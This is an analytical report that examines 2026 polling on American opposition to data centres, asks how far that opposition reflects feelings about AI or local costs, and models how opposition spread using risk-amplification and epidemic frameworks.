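This is the best evidence in any of these polls that AI itself puts people off, but it does not compare identical buildings. Nearly everyone uses online banking or streams video, so people could see what they would gain from the first kind of data centre. They may also have pictured a training centre as bigger and using more power, which would often be correct. ITIF also overstates the result by saying the banking version had majority support, when the figure was 42 per cent.

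The same survey asked respondents about ten things a developer might build in their own community. Data centres came last, with 26 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against, for net support of −20. Power plants and other electrical infrastructure scored +2 and warehouses +21. Seb Wride of Public First read this as a sign of growing concern about AI in general, and called data centres the front line of an otherwise intangible argument about its pace. If the 20-point difference between banking and AI training held at local level, it would account for about half of the 41-point gap between data centres and warehouses, and other objections to data centres would account for the rest.

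Two other polls tested the effect of mentioning AI and got contradictory results. Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. Some read that data centres power technologies such as AI, and others read that they store information and process data. *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (Change Research, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of the first group opposed building data centres nationally, against 51 per cent of the second. The wording made almost no difference when the question was about respondents' own area. But in a poll by Echelon Insights earlier in the year, support among Republicans fell from 49 to 24 per cent when the data centre was described as being for AI. Davis reports that result in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, a column that a data centre developer helps to fund.

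The explanation may be that by April most voters already assumed a new data centre was for AI, so leaving the word out did not stop them thinking of AI. Public First's question gave people a different purpose to think about, and their answers changed. If most voters do make that assumption, pollsters can no longer measure how AI affects opinions of data centres by leaving it out of the question.

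The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that wants stronger rules on AI, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57 per cent would keep a data centre out of their community if it came with no rules specific to AI, and 21 per cent would allow it. If it came with safety guardrails, 38 per cent would keep it out and 47 per cent would allow it.

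Guardrails on AI don't reduce cooling-fan noise or electricity bills, so a person who changes sides because of them was not objecting only to local effects. A third of the opponents in this poll changed sides. But some respondents may have taken the vague phrase "safety guardrails" to cover water, noise or fire. The phrase also sounds responsible, and people might have responded as warmly to "strict environmental standards" or "a binding agreement with the town". A third version of the question, with a condition unrelated to AI, would have shown whether they were responding to AI safety or to any sign of oversight.

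The AI Policy Institute overstates its result in one respect. It says that 72 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans would accept a data centre with guardrails, although only 47 per cent of all voters said they would allow one. The higher figures appear to come from a separate question in which people chose between a data centre with guardrails and one without. In that question, 74 per cent picked the guardrails, but some of them may have wanted neither and chosen the one they would mind less.

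Some people also say money would change their minds. In the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a June survey of more than 3,200 adults, 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their area. The researchers asked the 2,642 people who did not support one how large a one-off tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a typical county would cost a company about $240 million. In households with an income above $150,000, the median was $50,000.

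People who object to local costs should be willing to accept a data centre if they are paid enough, and most of those who did not support one were. This fits the review of earlier studies in *The Infrastructure Divide*, which describes public opinion as conditional acceptance. But 22 per cent of the people who did not support a data centre would accept only a payment above $1 million, if any. Some of them may be refusing to help AI, and others may love the place where they live. The question was also hypothetical, and people may have asked for more than they would accept, as they might when bargaining with a technology company. Austin told WVTF that in a later experiment by the same institute, direct payments worked better than other forms of investment but still did not bring support up to an average level. She thought that quieter equipment and cooling systems that use less water would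 probably not be enough either.

### People who use AI and people who don't

If the proxy explanation is right, people who like AI should mind data centres less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found little sign of this when it surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July 2026 (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected it to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, compared with 29 per cent of those who had used it many times or almost every day. Yet 64 per cent of the non-users and 60 per cent of the heavy users opposed a new data centre in their area.

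This is weaker evidence than it seems that opinions of data centres are separate from opinions of AI. Heavy users are less negative about AI than non-users by only 25 percentage points, so comparing the two groups would show only a quarter of any difference between critics and admirers of AI. For example, if people who expect AI to do harm were 30 points more likely than everyone else to oppose a data centre, opposition would be about 7.5 points higher among non-users than among heavy users. The actual difference was 4 points, and with only a few hundred people in each group, that figure could easily be 7 points too high or too low. The survey therefore rules out a very strong connection between opinions of AI and opinions of data centres, but not a substantial one.

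Age complicates the comparison too. Seventy per cent of adults under 30 opposed a local data centre, against 57 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Younger people tend to use AI more, so their opposition could hide any tendency for AI users to be more tolerant of data centres than non-users of the same age.

Another result from Annenberg is harder to reconcile with the proxy explanation, because opposition to data centres rose without a measured rise in dislike of AI. The share who opposed a local data centre rose from 49 per cent in an earlier survey, which ended in March, to 61 per cent by the summer, the largest change in any of Annenberg's questions about AI. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, not a significant change, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent.

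The proxy explanation could still be true in a modified form. People who already disliked AI may have learned only in the spring that data centres were part of it, and then extended their dislike to them. Moscovici's theory of objectification would predict roughly this. It would also predict that people who disliked AI in March changed their minds about data centres more than other people did, which Annenberg could check if it surveyed the same individuals both times.

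People also came to expect more harm from the buildings themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) compares answers to the same questions in January and in a survey of 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August 2026. The share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 per cent, for home energy costs from 38 to 50 per cent, and for the quality of life of people nearby from 30 to 49 per cent. Expected harm rose along with opposition, which supports the local-cost explanation.

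But the share of people with a negative view of data centres' effect on local jobs also rose, from 15 to 24 per cent, and the share with a negative view of their effect on local tax revenue rose from 12 to 21 per cent. Tax revenue is one of the few things data centres often bring. The affect heuristic could explain this, if a growing dislike of data centres lowered people's opinion of all their effects. News about tax breaks for developers could also explain some of the change.

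### The reasons people give

Few people who oppose data centres mention AI when they explain why. In April 2026 Gallup asked 2,054 members of its web panel to give their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution, about a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI.

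UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a similar result from a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 1,000 people, published in September. Sixty-five per cent opposed an AI data centre in their local community and 11 per cent supported one. When people explained their view, 28 per cent talked about the environment or natural resources, 15 per cent about land use and local disruption, 13 per cent about distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 per cent about bills. Jesse Rhodes, a co-director of the poll, concluded that opposition to data centres should not be taken as a stand-in for broader fears about AI.

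The 13 per cent figure probably understates the share of opponents who named AI. The four percentages add up to 66, almost exactly the share of respondents who opposed a data centre, which suggests they are percentages of everyone polled. NEPM also describes the 13 per cent as a share of those polled. If so, about one opponent in five named AI. *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (Cawley, 2026) reports a consistent result from a New York Times and Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters in the same month, with distrust or dislike of AI at 18 per cent.

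These numbers would be higher if people had to pick reasons from a list. For *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), Verasight surveyed 1,000 adults in May 2026 and asked them to tick everything they would think about if a company proposed a data centre in their community. Nearly 59 per cent ticked higher energy or water prices, compared with only 10 per cent of people in the Massachusetts poll who mentioned bills unprompted.

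The Virginia researchers asked their 3,200 respondents how far each of five factors had influenced their judgment: the development of AI, quality of life, the local economy, the environment and local resources. Close to 80 per cent of opponents considered all five, so a large majority of them gave AI at least some weight. Asked separately for their reasons, opponents most often wrote "water", "resources" and "environment", according to the UVA National Security Institute.

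An open question picks up what comes to mind first, and people rarely type out everything they think. A list reminds people of reasons they had not considered, and they can easily agree that all of them matter. The number of people whose opposition depends on AI lies somewhere between the few who mention it unprompted and the many who tick it on a list.

People may also give local reasons because these sound more respectable. They have a good motive to do this at a zoning hearing, where officials usually have to decide on grounds such as noise, traffic and land use, and arguments about superintelligence would achieve nothing. But people answering an anonymous web survey don't need to persuade officials, and most people in these polls were quite willing to criticise AI when asked about it directly.

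People's other answers suggest that their environmental reasons are sincere. Gallup found that 78 per cent of adults who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data centre, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not. Worry about the cost and supply of energy made much less difference, with opposition at 73 per cent among those who worried and 65 per cent among those who did not. This is consistent with Ansolabehere's finding that electricity prices matter less than politicians assume. These figures don't measure the gap between people who worry about AI and people who don't.

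Third Way, a centrist think tank, concluded from conversations with participants that opposition to data centres has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and the government. Most participants were open to a data centre if their community would receive the promised benefits, but they did not believe it would. This fits the Virginia finding about opportunistic developers, and it makes the explanations harder to separate. Distrust of OpenAI or Meta belongs to the proxy explanation, while distrust of a developer who might leave the town to pay the costs is an ordinary part of local disputes. A person can feel both about the same company.

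### Living near a data centre

Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI laboratories, polled 6,872 registered voters between 10 and 20 May 2026. Only 8 per cent of those who opposed data centres knew of one near their home. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* presented this as evidence that data centres have become a stand-in for anger about AI.

The 8 per cent figure proves nothing unless we also know what share of other voters knew of a data centre near home. In the same poll, 34 per cent of voters opposed a data centre near their home, so 1,000 typical voters would include 340 opponents, of whom 8 per cent, or about 27, would know of one nearby. The table shows what this would mean if the other 660 voters were less likely, equally likely or more likely than opponents to know of one.

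| Share of the other 660 who know of a data centre nearby | Number of people | Opposition among everyone who knows of one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 20 | 27 of 47, or 57 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 53 | 27 of 80, or 34 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 99 | 27 of 126, or 21 per cent |

In the first row, opposition among people with a data centre nearby is much higher than the 34 per cent average. In the second row it is the same as the average, and in the third it is lower. Milltown's 8 per cent is consistent with all three rows, because it is low mainly for the reason that few people, whatever their opinion, know of a data centre near them.

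Unlike Milltown's figure, Pew's data compare people who live near data centres with people who don't, identifying them by address rather than by whether they knew of one nearby. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of Americans lived within five miles of an operating data centre, and another 4 per cent lived that close to a planned one. Their views of the effects on the environment, energy costs and jobs were similar to everyone else's. Hatfield's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports the same pattern in Pew's data from the summer, when 60 per cent of adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area.

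This counts against a simple version of the local-cost explanation, in which people learn to dislike data centres by living beside them. But five miles is a long way for noise to travel. Most operating data centres are in cities, where many are small and easy to mistake for office blocks, and the large number of people living close to one suggests that most have never noticed it. Any increase in electricity prices would affect all of a power company's customers, wherever they live. Comparing people within half a mile of a large new campus with people a few miles further away would be more informative.

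Change Research tested the "not in my back yard" attitude more directly in April by asking the same people about different places. It found that 53 per cent opposed building data centres across the country, 65 per cent opposed building them in their local area, and 73 to 74 per cent opposed building one on property near their home. Feelings about AI cannot easily explain this rise of some 20 points, because an AI data centre runs AI wherever it stands. But "not in my back yard" feeling cannot explain why a majority opposed data centres even when the question did not place one near them. That opposition could come from worry about AI, the national electricity supply, or both.

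### Why the totals range from 34 to 71 per cent

Pollsters in 2026 have found that between 34 per cent (Milltown) and 71 per cent (Gallup) of Americans oppose a data centre near them. Part of the difference comes from whether people could decline to take a side. Gallup offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and nearly everyone chose one. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre. Many people wanted that option. In Pew Research Center's summer survey, 12 per cent had not heard of data centres at all, and between 18 and 32 per cent were unsure about each of the effects Pew asked about.

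The last column of the next table removes this difference by counting only the people who chose a side.

| Poll | Date | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT (Salata Institute) | November 2025 | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first survey | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
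| Change Research, local area | April 2026 | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners (Axios) | May 2026 | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second survey | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First and ITIF | August 2026 | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| New York Times and Siena (Cawley) | September 2026 | 61% | 34% | 64% |
| UMass Poll | September 2026 | 65% | 11% | 86% |

Annenberg's first survey and Gallup's took place at about the same time, but their totals differ by 22 points. The difference almost disappears among people who chose a side, so the neutral option is enough to explain it, even though Gallup's question mentioned AI.

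Poll results also depend on the date and on the place named in the question. Annenberg's figure rose by 12 points in four months with the same question, and Change Research found much larger increases since early 2025. Change Research also got different results for "your local area" and "near your home". A reader who compares a March poll about "your area" with a September poll about "your community" may mistake the effect of different wording for a change in opinion.

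None of this explains Milltown's result. Its poll came two months after Gallup's, and the question was about a data centre near people's homes, which should have raised opposition. The poll also oversampled five states with current data centre projects. Even among people who chose a side, fewer than half were opposed.

Harvard's low figure has the same problem. Its timing doesn't seem to explain it, because other polls from the end of 2025 found higher opposition. Tom's Hardware reports that 47 per cent of 4,000 people surveyed opposed a new AI data centre in their neighbourhood. Change Research found 52 per cent opposed in their local area in December. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that more than 60 per cent of registered voters opposed local "AI data centers" in a poll conducted that month by the same firm Harvard used.

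The surveys' results may differ because of the other questions they asked. Harvard's respondents compared a data centre with a petrochemical plant, a comparison that would favour the data centre, and also considered jobs and economic growth. Public First's respondents compared it with housing and roads. The form of the question can also make a large difference within one survey. In Milltown's sample, only 34 per cent opposed a data centre near their home, but 49 per cent supported a moratorium on building new ones and only 16 per cent opposed it. At least some voters who did not oppose a data centre near their home still wanted the country to stop building them for a while. Axios suggested that they were wary of the pace and terms of construction rather than of the buildings.

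### How much of the opposition depends on AI

Opposition to data centres across the country was 33 per cent when they were for training AI and 24 per cent when they were for banking and streaming, so the AI purpose accounts for about a quarter of the opposition to AI data centres. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, opposition fell by a third with guardrails on AI. Between an eighth and a fifth of opponents name AI without prompting. These methods have different flaws and give only a rough estimate, but they all suggest that a sizeable minority of opponents would change their minds if AI were not involved. Distance had at least as large an effect in Change Research's poll, which supports local effects as an explanation for opposition.

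The estimate could be too high, because a data centre that trains AI tends to need more power than one that stores photographs, and respondents who knew this may have objected to the power use rather than to AI. It could also be too low, because people who dislike AI may be more likely to believe that a data centre will drain the local river. Pollsters could test this by asking people how much water they expect two data centres of the same size to use, one run by a bank and the other by an AI company.

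## How opposition to data centres spread

Most of the opposition to data centres is recent. In March 2025, 65 per cent of American voters supported building data centres across the country and 14 per cent opposed it, according to Change Research. By April 2026, support had fallen to about 36 per cent and opposition had risen to 53 per cent. Annenberg recorded a 12-point rise in local opposition during months when views of AI barely changed, so an explanation has to cover how people heard about data centres and what they heard.

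### Repeated polls

Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, has asked voters the same question four times, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The table combines Heatmap's results with those from Change Research's question about people's local area.

| Date | Poll | Place in the question | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | Local area | 26% |
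| August 2025 | Heatmap | Near home | 42% |
| December 2025 | Change Research | Local area | 52% |
| February 2026 | Heatmap | Near home | 51% |
| April 2026 | Change Research | Local area | 65% |
| May 2026 | Heatmap | Near home | About 70% |
| August 2026 | Heatmap | Near home | 75% |

In Heatmap's polls, opposition grew fastest between February and May 2026, when it rose by about 19 points. It had risen by 9 points in the previous six months and rose by another 5 in the next three, perhaps because fewer people were left to persuade. Opinions also hardened, and by August more than 60 per cent of voters were strongly opposed. The share strongly in favour had fallen from 13 to 4 per cent in a year.

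These two series are less independent than they look, because Embold Research, which conducted Heatmap's August 2026 poll, belongs to Change Research. But a survey by the Washington Post and George Mason University found a similar change in Virginia using a different method, in which interviewers reached most of the 1,101 voters by telephone. Halper, Clement and colleagues report in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers* that the share of Virginia voters who said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in late March 2026.

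Some of the new opponents had no opinion before. The share of voters who took neither side on Change Research's local question fell from about 23 per cent in March 2025 to about 10 per cent in April 2026. But opposition rose by 39 points, roughly three times as much, so many people who had once welcomed a data centre must have changed their minds.

### From one event to distant effects

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause enormous public reactions, while serious ones, such as radon gas in homes, cause very little. They borrowed from communications theory the idea that a signal passes through a series of transmitters, each of which strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others before passing it on. For news of a hazard, these "amplification stations" include scientists,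 government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. The weakening of a signal, as with radon, is called attenuation.

The process usually starts with an event, such as an accident, a discovery or a report. One example is a planned data centre in Wyoming that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, for an unnamed customer. Kasperson and colleagues thought the effect of an event depends on its signal value, which is how strongly it suggests that a danger is new, worse than people believed or out of control. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm because people understand trains, whereas a small accident at a nuclear reactor can make them expect worse ones. A planned building injures nobody, but an unnamed customer may make people think somebody has something to hide.

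News of the event then spreads through the media and personal contacts. Heavy coverage can raise concern even when it is balanced, and so can drama and open disagreement among experts. The comparison with Wyoming's residents was dramatic and easy to repeat. *The Infrastructure Divide* found that four Reddit posts containing the headline's phrase "human occupants" drew a combined 41,641 upvotes and comments. Scientists' reports also spread this way. In September 2025 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 power-line projects from the previous year whose only purpose was to connect data centres in seven states, including Virginia. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95 per cent of that went into charges that all customers pay.

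People interpret such news together, checking their views against their neighbours'. At an event near Oneonta, New York, in August 2026, resident Geoff Doyle compared a power bill of $250.13 from October 2025 with one of $528.57 from July 2026, and blamed the state's roughly 135 data centres. He was comparing an autumn month with a summer one, and New York was not among the seven states in the scientists' analysis. Data centres may still have added to his bill, but listeners with high bills had little reason to ask how much.

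Groups can also discount good news. Loudoun County lowered its property taxes by 30 per cent over a decade in which data centres brought it a great deal of money, yet 51 per cent of its voters thought the centres were making their tax bills worse. They may not be wrong, because if the 30 per cent refers to the tax rate, the bill on a house that gained enough value could still have gone up.

These interpretations lead people to act. More than 700 Oneonta residents signed a petition to ban data centres in the town, and Representative Josh Riley promoted a bill that would make developers pay for the grid upgrades they need.

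Kasperson and colleagues compared the wider consequences to ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. Their example was a Swiss recall of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese. French cheesemakers expected to benefit, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25 per cent. Opposition to data centres has spread in a similar way. Virginians who live far from Loudoun County have turned against them too, and support for tax breaks for centres that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61 to 37 per cent between 2023 and 2026. By March 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills. A developer with a small, quiet project now has to overcome suspicion caused by other developers' projects.

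Kasperson and colleagues listed sabotage and terrorism among the possible consequences, and noted that a consequence can become a new event and start the process again. In 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor, and someone attacked the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Both attacks are signal events, because people can take them as a warning of much worse violence. Councillors elsewhere may now think about their own safety before they vote on a data centre. Companies may respond with more guards and more secrecy, which would give residents another reason to distrust them. We can't tell from two attacks how many opponents would condone violence, and very few people in the British survey about phone masts said they would consider arson.

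### Objections to the framework

The word "amplification" suggests that experts measure a risk correctly and the public then distorts it. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that two early critics, Rayner and Rip, objected to this assumption. The framework's original article denies that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. But it set out to explain strong reactions to minor risks, so someone has to decide which risks are minor. An article from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, raises the question of whether an amplified risk is "louder or riskier", meaning whether people are talking more about the danger or the danger itself has grown.

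Talk about data centres has grown, but so have the number and size of the projects, and it is unclear how much concern would be warranted. Garimella thinks the evidence for higher electricity bills is weak, while the Union of Concerned Scientists has itemised billions of dollars in costs that other customers are paying. Residents have their own evidence, such as noise and their bills. HSE's *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for the British safety regulator, rejected the idea that the public passively receives expert knowledge, and found that people combine it with personal experience. Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question treating public distrust as a deficit. Distrust of a developer that will not name its customer may be reasonable.

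Other critics doubt that anyone can test the framework. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, note that researchers lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has happened and have done little work on how it leads to ripples. An analyst could therefore probably find an example of every stage in any controversy, so finding them in the data centre dispute proves little.

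Bryce and colleagues tried to solve part of this problem by collecting 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021 about all kinds of risk, instead of searching for one subject. They identified 14 signal events that stood out from the usual level of coverage, and found that COVID-19 pushed other risks out of the news. The same method could show whether data centres stand out among the things Americans have worried about since 2025. Bryce and colleagues also mention research in which extensive coverage amplified a risk without any single event starting it. That may describe data centres better than the original version does, since their opponents can point to many local disputes but no equivalent of Three Mile Island.

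Kasperson and colleagues defend their work as a framework for organising evidence rather than a theory for making predictions. One study they cite, on the American opioid crisis, found the framework useful for sorting out the history but not for judging whether society had responded appropriately. The framework also cannot settle whether opposition to data centres is excessive.

### What Reddit users argued about

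For *The Infrastructure Divide*, published in November 2026, researchers searched Reddit for posts about data centres and kept 798, with 102,328 comments, from a period of more than a decade. Two people with engineering backgrounds agreed on rules for labelling each post as against data centres, in favour or neutral, and labelled a sample of 300. An AI model, DeepSeek v3.1, then applied the rules to every post.

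The researchers checked the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.656 between the model and each of them, so the model was fairly reliable, but less so than a second person would have been.

The researchers labelled 246 posts as against data centres, 96 as in favour and 456 as taking no side. Opposing posts drew 43,946 comments, about 8.5 times as many as the 5,154 on favourable posts. This is partly because there were more opposing posts, but they also averaged about 179 comments each, compared with 54 for favourable posts. The share of votes that were positive did not differ significantly between the two groups, so readers seem to have ignored favourable posts rather than disliked them. The researchers did not label comments separately, so the total for opposing posts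 will include some comments that defended data centres.

The researchers sorted the opposing posts into four clusters by argument. The largest, with 42.8 per cent, was about the use of scarce resources such as water and electricity. Disputed approvals and secrecy accounted for 34.2 per cent, political campaigns against data centres for 12.8 per cent, and the question of who benefits and who pays for 8.2 per cent. None of the clusters was about superintelligence or job loss.

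This result appears to support the local-cost explanation, but the method made it more likely. One labelling rule counted any post that expressed concern about water, electricity, costs or health as opposed. The researchers then formed the clusters from the model's short explanations of its labels, not from the posts themselves, and those explanations would naturally mention the concern that had triggered the rule. If a post complained about both water and lost jobs, the explanation could easily leave out the jobs. A search for "data center" also misses people who attack AI without mentioning the buildings.

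The subjects that attracted attention were different from the most common arguments. The five phrases with the most engagement in opposing posts came from three news stories: Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on new AI data centres, the Wyoming project, and a prediction by the head of IBM that spending on AI data centres would not pay off. The comments were mostly about power stations and cooling, so a politician's demand could bring readers to a discussion about electricity and water.

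The study has other limits. Reddit users do not represent the public, and the paper's counts are inconsistent, with 798 posts in some places and 795 in others, and either 246 or 243 opposing posts. Only 12 of the 96 favourable posts were suitable for an analysis of people's reasons, partly because the model had mislabelled some of the rest. The 8.5 ratio is therefore less exact than it looks. The data end in January 2026, just before the steepest rise in Heatmap's polls.

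### Stories that spread like diseases

The economist Robert Shiller uses a model of epidemics, published by Kermack and McKendrick in 1927, to describe how popular stories spread. It divides the population into three shares that add up to 1. S is the share who have not heard the story, I is the share who are telling it to others, and R is the share who have heard it and stopped telling it. The contagion rate c measures how readily the story passes from one person to another, and r is the rate at which people stop telling it. Three equations describe how the shares change over time:

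- dS/dt = −cSI
- dI/dt = cSI − rI
- dR/dt = rI

The term cSI is the rate at which people who have not heard the story hear it from a teller and start telling it themselves. At first almost everyone is in S, so the number of tellers grows only if c is greater than r. The number of tellers later falls as they meet fewer people who have not heard the story.

Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −(c/r)S, so S shrinks exponentially as R grows. Eventually nobody is telling the story. If almost nobody knew it at the start, the share F who eventually hear it satisfies F = 1 − e^(−(c/r)F). Shiller (2020), in *Narrative Economics and COVID-19*, points out that the final size of the epidemic depends only on c/r. About 80 per cent of people eventually hear the story if c/r = 2, and about 89 per cent if c/r = 2.5.

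Shiller (2019) suggests in *Narrative Economics* that a story's contagion rate depends on which other stories are circulating. He calls groups of connected stories constellations. His examples include the American arguments of the mid-1890s about basing money on silver as well as gold, which became linked to labour unrest and the politician William Jennings Bryan. Suppose that each person who hears that data centres raise electricity bills initially passes the story on to an average of two others, and that the story becomes 25 per cent more contagious when people tell it together with the story that AI will take their jobs. The average rises to 2.5, and in a simple epidemic model the share of people who never hear about the bills falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

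The gain is greater for a story that cannot spread by itself. With a ratio of 0.9, a story dies out almost immediately, but the same 25 per cent increase raises the ratio to 1.125, and the story eventually reaches about 21 per cent of people. Campaigners who care mainly about loss of control would therefore gain more by mentioning electricity bills than campaigners against high bills would gain by mentioning loss of control.

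All these numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data about AI. The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, whereas a television report can reach millions of people at once. It covers who hears a story but not who believes it. Combining stories could even make them less contagious, if people who would repeat a complaint about bills are embarrassed to repeat one about machines taking over.

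### Why opinion changed so quickly

One possible reason opposition spread so quickly is a bandwagon effect, in which people who had kept quiet about disliking data centres, or had never thought about them, join in when they see others object. This would help explain why Robinson Meyer, Heatmap's founding executive editor, found that opposition had grown across age groups, incomes, both parties, and cities and rural areas. But rising electricity bills could also explain this, since they could affect all of these groups. Pollsters could test for a bandwagon effect by telling half of their respondents how many other people are opposed and comparing the two halves' answers.

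Voters may also be following politicians. Sanders and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, have both criticised data centres and their effect on jobs, so people on the left and the right could hear the message from someone they trusted. But President Trump made AI infrastructure a priority and attacked communities that blocked projects, as TechRadar reported. If voters mainly followed their party's leaders, most Republicans should have stayed in favour, yet by August 2026 Republican opponents of a nearby data centre outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points.

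Politicians' influence may explain the gap between the parties better than it explains the overall rise. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a July 2026 poll in which 53 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 33 per cent of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home. Opposition had grown faster among Harris voters. Some politicians also seem to be responding to voters rather than leading them. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, said that data centres and AI came up at every campaign stop.

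The simplest explanation for the spread of opposition is that developers proposed many more data centres, often in places that had never had one. When Change Research asked voters for comments in March 2025, several named projects in their own area, including Elon Musk's supercomputer in Memphis. Proposals can also influence people who live nowhere near the site, because each one gives journalists a story and local groups a reason to organise. Proximity cannot be the whole reason for opposition, because Pew found that people living within five miles of a data centre held much the same views as everyone else.

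Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". People in other countries also use chatbots and worry about AI, so fear of AI alone is unlikely to have produced the American opposition. The scale of data centre construction in the US is a more likely reason, although politics and electricity prices also vary between countries.

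Some supporters of data centres suspect that somebody organised the opposition. Part of it is openly organised, and the civil rights organisation NAACP and the environmental groups Sierra Club and Earthjustice have joined local campaigns. The investor Paul Graham argued that the Chinese government presumably funds American opposition to data centres, because a well-organised Chinese government would do so and it is well organised. His argument suggests a motive but is not evidence that China paid anyone. China also had reasons not to fund the opposition, since it would risk a scandal if anyone found out and the movement was growing quickly without its money.

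A hidden campaign could flood Reddit with fake accounts, and counts of posts and comments would not reveal it. Pollsters surveyed Virginia's voters by telephone, so fake accounts could not have been counted among them. The change among those voters was therefore real, though propaganda could have influenced some of them.

Shiller's model gives a rough idea of how far a planted story could spread. Suppose a campaign gets 1 per cent of the population to start telling a story that almost nobody knew. If the ratio c/r is 2, the story ends up reaching 80.0 per cent of people, compared with 79.7 per cent without the campaign. If the ratio is 0.9, it reaches about 7 per cent and dies out. In the model, a planted story spreads widely only if people like repeating it, and such a story would probably have spread anyway, though more slowly. A campaign could have a larger effect by finding a version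 that people are more likely to repeat. Evidence of such a campaign might include leaked plans, records of payments, or the same unusual phrases appearing at the same time in towns with no other connection.

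## Data centres as a place where the public can act against AI

Someone who has heard that AI threatens their job or their electricity bill has few ways to do anything about it. Americans do not vote on whether OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new model. But the data centres that run these models need land, zoning approval, permits, electricity and usually water, and public bodies control at least some of these. Some opponents explain their own campaigns this way. In an essay for The Guardian (2026), Astra Taylor and Saul Levin reject the "not in my back yard" label and present blocking data centres as a way to demand democratic control over AI and rules on its safety.

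### From application to withdrawal

In 2025 a developer sought a zoning exemption to build a billion-dollar data centre, reportedly for Meta, in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. Planning commission meetings there usually draw about three people, but hundreds came on September 23. More than a hundred people spoke against the plan, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. In November the township stopped all data centre development for six months, and the developer later withdrew.

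The Howell residents used a hearing and a moratorium. The table shows other points at which people can intervene, most of which are described in *Harvard scholar* (Mural, 2026) or *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026).

| What the developer needs | Who decides | What residents can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land with suitable zoning | Planning commission and council | Speak at hearings, petition for a referendum | Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned the rezoning of about 546 acres |
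| Permits without a long wait | Council, county or state | Ask for a moratorium | Merrillville, Indiana, paused data centres for a year |
| Water and sewers | Local utility | Lobby its board | In April 2026 a utility near Detroit refused service to data centres for a year |
| Tax breaks | Council or state | Oppose the deal | Ohio's governor paused tax breaks for AI facilities |
| Electricity | Power company and state regulators | Elect different regulators | Georgia elected Democrats to its utility commission for the first time in over 20 years |
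| Friendly officials | Voters | Vote them out | Festus, Missouri, removed council members in April 2026 |

States can take away some of local governments' power over data centres, as West Virginia did in 2025. In Hood County, Texas, officials rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to prevent it. Mural reports that developers have also sued Saline Township in Michigan and Chatham County in North Carolina to overturn zoning decisions.

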